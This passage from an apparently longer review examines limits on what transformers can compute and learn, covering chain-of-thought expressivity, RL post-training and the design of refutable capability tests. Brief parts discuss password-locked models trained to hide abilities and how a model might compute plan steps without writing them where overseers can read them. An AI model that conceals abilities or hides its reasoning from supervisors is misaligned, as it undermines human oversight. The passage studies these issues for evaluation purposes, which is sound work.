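Another limit needs no unproved assumption. In 2024 Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved that a transformer with L layers cannot carry out a certain chain of L dependent lookups in one pass if the prompt is long enough. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates that for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model with 28 layers, "long enough" is a number of tokens with more than 10³⁴ digits.

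### Writing out the steps

A model can avoid this limit by using chain of thought. If it writes down the order of the cards after every move, it only has to read the latest order, apply the next move and write the result. Each step is the same size however long the list of moves is.

The table shows how much various additions expand what a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log n bits of precision can compute. The chain-of-thought results come from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey. The last two rows come from *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025).

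| Addition | What the transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought of about log n tokens | Still at most TC⁰ |
| Chain of thought of about n tokens | Anything a computer can do in about n steps, and nothing that needs more than about n² |
| Chain of thought as long as some fixed power of n | Exactly P |
| Chain of thought of unlimited length | Anything a Turing machine can |
| Blank tokens, up to some fixed power of n | Exactly TC⁰ |
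| Blank tokens, with a block of layers repeated about log n times | Exactly TC¹, which contains NC¹ |

A Turing machine moves a head along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer has no tape, so it simulates the machine by writing a token for each step that records which way the head moved and what symbol it wrote. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position, and reads off the symbol written then. Attention is well suited to all three operations.

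Blank tokens, or padding, let a model do more work in parallel but give it no more successive steps, so they do not take it beyond TC⁰. Repeating layers adds steps without adding weights. With about log n repetitions for an input of length n, a padded transformer can track five cards at every length, whether or not TC⁰ equals NC¹. These results are less sensitive to the idealisation than the ones about parity. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* finds that precision and the number of successive steps affect what a padded transformer can compute, while most other design choices do not. But Merrill and Sabharwal assume average hard attention, and they note that a real model's approximation to it breaks down on long enough inputs.

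Chain of thought also makes a large difference in practice. Kurtulush gave three small models the same questions twice, once with room for little more than an answer and once with up to 2,048 tokens of working. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 23% to 91%. On multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, the three models gained 0 to 5 percentage points.

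Kurtulush classes the maths problems as "P-complete", meaning as hard as anything in P, and the knowledge questions as TC⁰. These labels are loose analogies, because complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with input size, and a benchmark is a finite list of questions. A GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps, and a model with 28 layers may be able to carry out that many in one pass. So the experiment shows that writing out the steps helps these models a great deal, but not that a single pass could never represent the answers.

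The limit on how many successive steps a model can compute in a single pass may be more useful for supervising AI than for ruling out dangerous capabilities. If a plan takes more steps than the model's layers allow, the model has to write some of them as text, where people can look for them. This helps only if the text is readable, and a model that repeats its layers could compute more of the steps without writing them down.

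### Tasks larger than a forward pass

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that language models and agents will fail at complex tasks because the size of a forward pass is fixed. For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, the paper estimates that a model performs about N²·d operations, whatever the question, so it cannot correctly do a task that needs more. The paper's theorem is that if the prompt contains a task needing n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N, a language model or an agent built on one will "unavoidably hallucinate".

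One pass can do only a limited amount of arithmetic, but the formula can greatly underestimate that amount. Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 operations when a small Llama model processed 17 tokens. In that model d is 3,072, so N²·d is less than 900,000. Nearly all the operations come from multiplying by the model's three billion weights, which the formula leaves out because it assumes that N is much larger than d.

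Matrix multiplication, one of their examples, does not fit the argument either. The usual method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, but the prompt must contain both matrices, so N is at least 2n². If n is 100, the task takes a million multiplications, while N² is at least 400 million. The task also does not require n³ steps. Aaronson reports an OpenAI proof that the work needed grows roughly as n to the power 9/4.

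The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, a 1965 result showing that computers can solve some problems in about n³ steps but not in about n². It doesn't show that any particular task on Sikka and Sikka's list is one of those problems.

The most serious gap in Sikka and Sikka's argument is between what a model can compute in one pass and what it can compute over a whole response. A model that writes a thousand tokens runs a thousand passes. One of their examples is listing every string of a given length, but that list would itself contain an enormous number of tokens, each with its own pass. They say that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, "intuitively" don't escape the limit, for two reasons. The first is that each pass is the same size as before, but this doesn't matter if the computation can be divided into small steps, and the result about P shows that tasks needing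 n³ steps can be. The second is that models have too small a token budget for many complex tasks. This is correct for large enough tasks, but it is a limit on computing resources rather than on what the network can represent.

Sikka and Sikka also argue that agents cannot check each other's work. They say an agent would have to compare about 10¹⁷ routes to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. This assumes that the agent uses no shortcuts, but an exact method from 1962 needs fewer than a billion steps for 20 cities, and an agent can run it on a laptop.

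The theorem fails most clearly when it is extended to agents, which is the extension that makes it sound relevant to danger. A program that an agent calls runs on an ordinary processor and has no N²·d limit. Sikka and Sikka themselves accept that several models working together can do more than one. The theorem still limits a model that answers immediately, without writing out intermediate steps or using tools, but none of the companies' thresholds for dangerous capabilities requires a model to work that way.

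### The Deterministic Horizon

A network can nearly always fail at a task that it is able to represent. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on puzzles that involve putting 8 to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Using chain of thought, GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30, and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. Guo and colleagues define a model's horizon as the depth at which its accuracy falls to 50%, and they found horizons between 19 and 31.

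Lack of room in the network does not explain this. Sixteen items have about 2⁴⁴ possible orders, so keeping track of them takes about 44 bits. Guo and colleagues estimate that attention in a model of this size could in principle distinguish more than 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ states. They propose instead that attention spreads more thinly as the working gets longer, so that later steps go wrong more often. For GPT-4o they put the chance of an error at step i at about 0.02 + 0.001i. The probability of getting m steps right is then at most

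exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1)),

which is 50% at 22 steps and 34% at 30. The match with the results is not independent evidence, since they chose the two numbers to fit the data. Most of the loss at 22 steps comes from the constant 2% error, which would bring success down to 50% by 35 steps even if errors did not become more common.

The main evidence that the horizon is a fundamental limit, one that training cannot move, is an experiment on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. Training it further on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length raised its accuracy on deep puzzles by only 0.9 percentage points. Guo and colleagues take this to support a ceiling set by the architecture, but they grant that larger models and more data would be needed to tell whether the architecture is the cause. One of their results suggests that the ceiling can move. The small reasoning model o3-mini had the furthest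 horizon, 31, ahead of the larger o3 at 29, and they attribute this to the way it reasons.

Guo (2026), in a thesis also called *The Deterministic Horizon*, makes the much stronger claim that past a critical depth "no amount of training moves it". The proof assumes a "sparse-task hypothesis" about the model's reasoning, so the claim is conditional. The thesis also puts the horizon of GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model, at about 24, while the conference paper, which used a different set of tasks, puts GPT-4o's at 22. If the horizon depends that much on the task, it is hard to treat as a property of the architecture alone.

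The horizon excludes very little for an agent with tools. When Guo and colleagues gave the models an exact solver, accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 was 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% without it. The remaining failures came from mistakes in passing the puzzle to the solver and the answer back. The solver helped at every depth, and Guo and colleagues recommend using one. A less reliable tool would presumably help less.

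The paper limits its claim to tasks where the model has to keep an exact state and any error means failure. The claim does not cover open-ended work such as conversation, or problems where an approximate answer will do. But ordinary programs do best at tasks with exact states and exact rules, so the limit applies mostly where a model can most easily hand the work to a program. To rule out a dangerous capability this way, a sceptic would need to find a dangerous task that requires exact tracking over many steps and that no program can take over.

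### What memory and cost still limit

The proof that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine assumes an unlimited chain of thought. Real models have a context window, the largest number of tokens they can take in at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example. A model working alone has to stop when the window is full. An agent can save its results to a file, clear the window and carry on, as a processor with a small working memory uses a disk. The window then limits how much the agent can consider at once, and the agent can't use a fact in the file if it doesn't know to look for it.

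Writing out steps is also slow. At 100 tokens a second, a model that used one token per step would take nearly four months to follow a program for a billion steps, while an ordinary processor would take about a second. An agent therefore depends on running code for long exact calculations. Taking away its ability to run code would significantly limit it, but developers or users impose that restriction, and whoever controls the system can lift it.

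Tools do not help with calculations too long for any computer. Searching through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, checking a billion billion a second, takes about 40,000 years. An attacker whose plan depends on finishing such a search will fail, with or without AI, unless there is a shortcut.

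## Limits on what training can find

### The biological anchors dispute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when AI would transform the economy. Cotra used "biological anchors", such as the computation in a human brain or in all of evolution, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do this. Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 would be good enough to train it with that much computation. Jennifer Lin challenged this assumption in April 2022 in *a review of the bio anchors report*.

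Cotra justified the assumption partly with the universal approximation theorem. Lin objected that the theorem is about what a network can represent, whereas the forecast depends on what training finds. Lin then used a book by the physicists Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, which derives a formula for the function a wide feedforward network has learned by the end of training. Lin concluded that such networks in practice search approximately "the space of linear models with all possible features".

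A linear model in this sense has the form

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + w₃φ₃(x) + …

Each feature φ is a function of the input, such as x₁, x₁² or x₁x₂, and training sets the weights w. The model is linear in the weights but not in the input, so it can fit complicated curves. Its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the answers in the training data, in which the examples most like the new input usually count most.

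A reader of the review asked which computations this rules out, since a model with all possible features sounds extremely powerful. The reader also asked why the result would apply to other kinds of networks, and why a cleverer training strategy could not produce something dangerous.

Lin replied that regression, meaning fitting a model like the one above, is a very limited form of computation for a network to do when someone uses it. For example, it rules out the use of memory. Lin granted that the review neither had nor was meant to offer a clear argument about other kinds of network. The review was meant to show that the theorem is no evidence for the forecast, and to illustrate how someone might properly argue for a limit, by working out a similar theory for other architectures.

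Lin was right about the theorem, but as the reader pointed out, the argument does not cover the systems people now build. A transformer that writes a chain of thought uses the text as memory. Even plain feedforward networks may be less limited than the word "regression" suggests. *MLPs Learn In-Context* (2024) shows that these networks can work out a new rule from examples in the input, without changing their weights, using about as much computation as transformers.

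According to the judges' summary in *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin*, the review also objected that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that is small enough to search and contains one capable of general intelligence. Another commenter thought the whole disagreement was a difference in intuition. In this commenter's view, Lin gave about a 50% chance to the brain having some special design that current methods would miss, Cotra gave about 10%, and even 5% was generous. Lin accepted the description and asked for more work on estimating that probability, since it could matter more to a forecast than everything else in the calculation.

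### 99 + 1

The most concrete example in the dispute was addition. Suppose someone trains a feedforward network on all 5,050 sums of two whole numbers that come to less than 100. The network has separate outputs for the hundreds, tens and ones digits. The hundreds digit is 0 in every example, so training pushes that output towards 0 for every input. Given 99 + 1, the network will almost certainly give an answer below 100. A bigger network or more passes through the same data would not help.

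The network failed because the hundreds digit was 0 in every training sum, not because the network was linear. The model f(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b is also linear, with only two features, but it outputs one quantity instead of three digits. When it is trained on the same 5,050 sums, the examples 1 + 0 = 1 and 0 + 1 = 1 are enough to fix both weights at 1, and the model then gives 100 for 99 + 1.

One can also teach the network to add one column at a time, as children do. A single rule for two digits and a carry has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, but only 145 of them occur in sums below 100. The missing cases include 9 + 0 with a carry, which 99 + 1 requires. If the network instead adds the carry as a separate step, each step involves only two digits. All 100 pairs of digits occur in the ones column of the training data, so a network that has learned them and applies the same rule at every step can add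 numbers of any length.

The example therefore supports a claim about only one network, one way of writing the answers and one training set. Two procedures can learn to add from small sums, so the example does not support the broader claim that none can.

### Adding longer numbers

Transformers have a similar problem with length. In ordinary training, they learn to add numbers of the lengths they have seen but fail on longer ones. Since 2023, researchers have found several ways to improve performance on longer numbers.

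In 2023, Samy Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers on five-digit addition and got them to add 15-digit numbers by encoding the distance between tokens instead of each token's absolute position. This change did not work for multiplication, but adding 10 to 50 long multiplication examples to the training set did.

In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues trained a model to add numbers of up to 20 digits, and it reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. They labeled each digit with its place in its own number so that the model could line up the columns. They also started the labels from a random point in each training example, so training covered labels as high as those in a 100-digit number even though the numbers were short. Otherwise the higher labels would have gone unused in training, which is the same problem as the idle hundreds digit.

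Yongchao Zhou and colleagues went from 40 digits to 100 in the same year, with more than 98% accuracy. However, their results varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The same recipe could succeed in one run and fail in another, so a single failed run is poor evidence of a limit.

A model can also produce its own longer training examples. In 2025 Nayoung Lee and colleagues trained a model to add numbers of up to 10 digits, had it solve slightly longer sums, filtered out answers that looked wrong, trained it on the rest and repeated the process. The model got to 100 digits with no sign of levelling off.

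None of these models is known to add numbers of every length correctly. Transformers trained this way may always fail at some length. But changes in the training have moved that length several times, so anyone claiming that they always fail should say which training method the claim covers.

### A theorem about longer reasoning

Experiments like these don't show whether the success was luck. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is not luck in one simplified setting. In that setting, a single-layer transformer learns, by the usual small adjustments to its weights, to follow a state through a series of changes, writing down the state after each one.

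How far a model generalises from short series of changes to longer ones depends on the kind of change. On a dial with six positions, exactly one turn moves it from any given position to any other. A model trained on short problems of this kind also solves much longer ones, up to about dᶜ changes, where d is the greatest length possible in the setting and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If the problem is instead to follow one card in a pack of five through a series of shuffles, 24 different shuffles move the card from second place to fifth, and the model generalises only to some fixed multiple of the length it trained on.

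Huang and colleagues trace the difference to attention. To take the next step, the model has to find the current state and the next change in a long text. Its attention concentrates sharply on these two items with the dial, but with the cards some of it goes to other parts of the text, which matters more as the text gets longer.

Self-training can overcome the limit for cards. At each stage the model writes out solutions twice as long as before and trains on them, and the proof shows that it can then solve problems twice as long again. About log d stages are enough to reach length d, so 20 stages are enough for a length of a million. In experiments with five cards, the model matched its performance on the dial after several stages.

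Theorists already knew that, with the right weights, a transformer that writes out its steps can solve the five-card problem from the previous section. Huang and colleagues proved that ordinary training finds such weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee the same for commercial models, because its setting is artificial and the training examples include the intermediate steps. But it refutes the general claim that training can never find a procedure that works at lengths beyond those in its data.

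### How many examples a learner needs

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite set H of functions, that one of them is perfect, and that the learner picks any function that fits all its examples. Then

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

random examples are enough to keep the error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

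If H contains every program 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and for an error rate of 1% and 99% confidence, m is only about 7,400. If H instead contains every possible way of answering yes or no to a 100-bit question, m is about 9 × 10³¹, which is around 70 times the number of possible questions. Restricting the set of candidates makes learning feasible. MLweb's *Restricted model spaces* explains that most learning algorithms search a restricted set rather than all functions.

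This also partly answers the question Lin's reader asked about "all possible features". A large set of features lets a model fit almost anything, but it also makes the result very sensitive to noise in a limited sample, as *convex feature learning* (2026) points out. If inputs can be repeated, 100 inputs give 176,851 features made from products of up to three inputs, and about 47 trillion from products of up to ten. A model that treated all these features alike would need an enormous amount of data to choose between them.

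The formula has two important gaps. It counts the examples needed but leaves out the computation, and nobody can try 2¹⁰⁰ programs one by one. It also assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the examples. The sum 99 + 1 never occurs among sums below 100, so a network trained only on those can get it wrong and still satisfy the guarantee.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in its best-known form in 1996, is about cases outside the training data. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a learner has seen the answers to six. Four functions fit those answers, one for each way of answering the other two. If all four are equally likely, any learner, including a transformer or a person, gets half of the unseen answers right on average, the same as flipping a coin.

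The theorem is correct, but it gives no reason to expect failure on real data, because the functions people care about are not equally likely. If they were, knowing 5,050 sums would not help with the next one, and people could not learn arithmetic either. The theorem does show that a learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others, to succeed at all. Lecture notes by Riddle (1998) describe the bias of an ordinary feedforward network as roughly "smooth interpolation between data points". If two nearby training examples have the answer yes and no example between them has the answer no, the network will tend to answer yes for all inputs in between.

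The bias matters more than the number of functions a network can represent. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could memorise photographs with randomly assigned labels, so they could represent nearly any labelling. When trained on real labels, the same networks did well on photographs they had never seen, which we could not have predicted by counting the functions they could represent.

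So a sceptic who appeals to sample complexity or no-free-lunch theorems has to show that a particular method's bias is wrong for a particular task. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues lacked this step. Sceptics can reasonably ask optimists to show that the bias is right for the task, since a bias that suits photographs or English prose may suit something else badly.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

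In 2022 Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved that for certain problems an accurate and stable network exists, but no training algorithm can produce it. A network is stable if a small change in its input makes only a small change in its output. According to the University of Cambridge's account of the result, more data does not help.

A toy problem shows how this can happen. Someone measures m = au + bv and wants to recover u and v by choosing the pair with the smallest |u| + |v|. When a and b are positive, the answer is u = m/a and v = 0 if a is larger, and u = 0 and v = m/b if b is larger. A tiny network can apply either rule. But a training program can read only finitely many digits of a and b. If those digits agree, it can't determine which rule to build into the network, and a later digit may make either choice wrong.

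The theorem shows that for any whole number K above 2, there are problems for which a good network exists, but no algorithm can, with probability greater than 1/2, produce one whose answers are correct to K digits. For the same problems, some algorithm reaches K − 1 digits, though there is no upper limit on the data it may need. Another algorithm reaches K − 2 digits with few examples.

If K is 10, training can easily reach eight correct digits, which is more than almost any weapon or cyberattack could need. If K is 3, it can easily reach only one, and that limit might matter. The theorem does not give the value of K for any practical task, so on its own it does not usefully limit how often a system succeeds. It matters mainly to people who need a guarantee. Colbrook says that it is "completely fine in some situations for an AI to make mistakes" if it is honest about them, and Hansen gives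 disease diagnosis and self-driving cars as areas where instability is a liability.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Much of the current argument is about how far training can take a model beyond its data. Sceptics hold that training on text gives a model the skills the text displays, and that reinforcement learning afterwards only makes the model use them more reliably.

There is a good reason to suspect this. In the usual method, a model makes a group of attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Each attempt gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and training makes it more or less likely according to its advantage,

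A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more common. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing. So it seems a model can only learn to do what it already does occasionally.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but not pass@256, it has probably made existing abilities more reliable. If the model starts to solve problems that it failed in all 256 attempts before training, reinforcement learning has probably added new abilities.

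Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it, given 128 attempts at each. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

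Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's working on 25 school maths problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did extend its range. So the limit they propose applies to reinforcement learning as practised in 2025, not to the networks themselves.

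Later work shows how small the changes made by reinforcement learning can be. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a model with 4 billion weights and a copy that had gone through reinforcement learning on 120 competition problems. The original solved 10.0% on the first attempt and the copy 19.3%. They then had the original write the solutions, but substituted the copy's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the original's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the original begin with the word "Alright", as the copy always did, recovered 35% by itself.

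This fits the view that the original model already had most of the skill. But the few tokens substituted from the copy added something it lacked. The original solved 18.4% of the problems with the copy's choices, and 14.7% when Zhang and colleagues used its own first choice at the same positions, after the same opening word. Knowing where to check a result or change direction is a large part of being good at mathematics.

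### Problems that a model had never solved

The best evidence on the other side comes from tasks on which the starting model never succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a new language for describing the factories, so no model could have seen a solution. The starting model, which had 4 billion weights, solved none of the puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each.

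Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as the formula predicts. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a factory passed, which got the model to complete a puzzle very occasionally. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 training steps. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all the test puzzles.

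The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the success rate stayed at zero throughout. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only with the right kind of puzzle. Puzzles about matching colour patterns helped, while equally difficult ones that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

Sun and colleagues also measured how far a learned skill generalizes. They trained the model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing in moving boxes, then tested it on problems that differed from the training problems to varying degrees.

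| Test problems | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Moderately harder | 15–50% |
| Much harder | Under 10% |
| New combinations of trained skills | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic bouncing | Near zero |

These results are the closest thing in this literature to a measured limit. They come from a small model after 300 training steps, so they may be weak evidence of what a larger model could learn, but they suggest where a sceptic should look.

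A large model has read so much that it can be hard to tell what is new to it. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language with known rules. Each rule replaces a short string with a single letter, and the task is to reduce a long string to one letter. The model could write only 256 tokens, too few for the ordinary solution to the harder problems. To solve those, it had to find shortcuts that combine several rules in one step, which were not in its first training.

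Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Because the rules were known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step, and they found that most of the shortcuts were valid. Training the model only on its own successful solutions worked less well, because lucky solutions often contain bad steps and the model learns to copy them. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that are common in failures.

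They repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-weight language model that simplified logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. The starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one shortcut that nobody had shown it or required it to use, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

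These results are less dramatic than they look because of the limit on length. The starting model failed partly because it had no room for the long solution, and it might have solved more problems with a higher limit. It learned to do in a few steps what it could partly do in many. The shortcuts also depended on the first training. They never reliably appeared when the examples in the artificial language rarely applied several reductions in a row.

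### Why both sides have evidence

A model can gain and lose abilities in the same training run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model became able to solve some new problems but lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, the total rose above its starting point on difficult benchmarks.

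*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) got a similar result with only 128 problems that the starting model could not solve. Training began near the end of each solution and gradually moved the starting point back. The model did at least as well on average as one trained in the ordinary way on 2,000 problems, and its success on competition mathematics improved at every number of attempts up to 256.

Part of the disagreement is also about whether a more reliable use of old abilities should be called a "new" one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the simple skills that make up a complex one. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, and 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step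 to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time and has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts.

It makes no difference to the danger whether training creates an ability or makes an existing one more reliable. A model that goes from one success in a million to one in eight has become far more useful to an attacker. If the untrained model already succeeds once in a hundred attempts, an attacker who can check the results may not need the training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary users, for whom repeated attempts and automatic checking can turn rare successes into solved problems.

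### How far is "far from the data"?

A claim that training cannot produce skills far from its data needs a measure of distance. Without one, a sceptic can always say after a success that it was close to the data. Alpöge, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no earlier text contained, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians verified it. A sceptic could answer that each step resembles steps in published proofs, which may well be true. But if that makes the proof close to the data, then a great deal else is close too, probably including most cyberattacks, which tend to combine known kinds of flaw.

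Reinforcement learning also seems to be good at combination. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that models trained on worked examples favour the combinations they have seen most often, and that rewarding the final result reduces this bias. This finding is consistent with the 60–70% success rate on new combinations of bouncing balls and boxes.

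Each of these experiments gave the model some way to get started, such as partial credit, easier problems of the right kind, part of a solution or a better model to copy. A sceptic could therefore make the more precise claim that current reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from when no such help is available and the model succeeds less than once in, say, a trillion attempts. This is a limit on resources, since more computing power allows more attempts, but it could last for a long time.

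A limit on what training can find would not protect computer systems very well. A program learning to break into them can get partial credit for causing a crash or reading a protected file, it can practise on thousands of published flaws, and each attempt takes few resources. The limit is more plausible for creating a new kind of pathogen, because an experiment can take weeks and a failed one often doesn't show what to change. Anyone using the limit to rule out that danger would still have to show that simulations, published results and help from human biologists cannot provide the missing information.

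## Designing a test that could refute the claim

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a conference panel on which well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and high scores on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored between 50% and 60% on these schemas, and the prediction was that no method would reach 80% in that time.

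The words "least impressive" matter most because the least impressive thing the claim rules out is closest to the supposed limit, so a false claim will fail there first. Anyone can safely predict that AI will not win next year's Nobel Prize in Literature, and we learn little when that prediction comes true.

Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had no real model of progress. That is a little harsh on forecasters, who can have good reasons to think a goal is decades away without knowing which steps towards it will come first. The question is fairer to people who make limitation claims, because a claim that AI will never do something also covers the next two years. A physicist who says perpetual motion is impossible can immediately name a simple device that nobody will build, such as a wheel that keeps a small bulb lit without any source of energy.

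### What to write down first

Suppose someone claims that language models without tools will never solve more than 10% of problems that require following an exact procedure for thousands of steps. The table shows what they should write down before anyone runs the test. The example is invented, and current models may already pass the test.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Task | 200 new problems, each giving the order of five cards and 10,000 shuffles, and asking for the final order |
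| System class | Any transformer language model with a chain of thought, but no tools, stored notes or human help |
| Budget | One attempt of at most a million tokens per problem |
| Elicitation | An outside team has three months to improve the prompts and train the model further |
| Human baseline | Ten careful people with pencil and paper, each attempting one problem |
| Judge | A named person with no stake in the result, using a program to check the answers |
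| Deadline | 31 December 2028 |
| Refuting result | At least 40 of the 200 answers correct |

The score needed to refute the claim should be based on the success rate in the claim. On a 200-question test, a system with a true success rate of 10% will average 20 correct answers and will get 40 or more less than once in 10,000 tests. If refutation required all 200 answers to be correct, a system could clearly violate the claim without refuting it.

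The deadline sets a date on which other people can count the claim as having survived a test, but the claim is still "never", not "not before 2029". How much surviving the test supports the claim depends on how hard anyone tried to refute it, which is why elicitation matters so much.

Weak elicitation can make a model fail a test just as a real limit would. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply long numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, which labeled each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Tom Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving a trained model, including better prompts and tools, and estimated that most helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would.

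Testers can check their elicitation methods by looking for an ability they know is there. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring the abilities out without it. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. If a team cannot recover an ability its colleagues have hidden, its failure to find other abilities is weak evidence that they are absent.

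The human baseline shows whether the task separates AI systems from people. If careful people also get most of the card problems wrong, a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks an ability they have. Trying the task on people or an ordinary program also reveals problems that have no solution.

The judge decides cases that the written rules don't settle. For example, if a company built a small calculator into its model, the judge would decide whether it counts as a tool.

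### Ruling out other explanations

A model can fail a test because it misread the instructions, ran out of space or declined a tedious task, and it can pass because it had memorized the answer. To isolate the proposed limit, a tester needs two versions of a task that are as similar as possible, except that only one requires the ability the limit rules out. If a model passes the version that doesn't require this ability and fails the one that does, any explanation that applies equally to both is unlikely.

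Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built a good example in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. In their task, a hidden rule turns a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. The rule is a long list of terms, each with its own switch. A term counts when its switch is on and three particular bits, out of twelve, are all 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms count.

The model is given the first terms on the list and 32 new examples, and has to find the next term. To do this, it must compute what the known terms contribute to each example, cancel that contribution, and identify which three bits explain what is left. A longer list requires more work of the same kind.

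Koplow and colleagues took care to block shortcuts. They picked the terms at random, so earlier terms give no clue to the next. The examples are almost useless without the list, because the known terms scramble the outputs. They confirmed this with simulated solvers. A solver with both the list and the examples did well at every length they tried, while solvers with only part of the information failed once there were 31 or more known terms. Guessing succeeds once in 220 tries.

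They then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code. The table gives correct answers out of completed attempts.

| Known terms | Sol alone | Opus alone | Sol with code | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

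The models understood the task, since they could do it with 15 terms. They also had all the information they needed, since they could do it with code. In another experiment, two smaller models solved one step with code and then had to do the next step with their working program still in view but no way to run it. They got fewer than 1% right, even with three chances to revise, so they needed to be able to run the program as well as see it.

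This is strong evidence that these models, working alone, could not carry out the long calculation under the conditions of the test. A better prompt or further training might change that. The same experiment refutes the claim for systems that include tools, at least up to 255 terms.

### Correcting a test without moving the goalposts

After a system passes a test, people often decide that the task never required the ability in question. They may be right, since nobody knew in 1979 how well fast search could play chess. But if they can decide this after every success, no result can refute their claim. Banning all changes to the test would be no better, because tests do contain mistakes.

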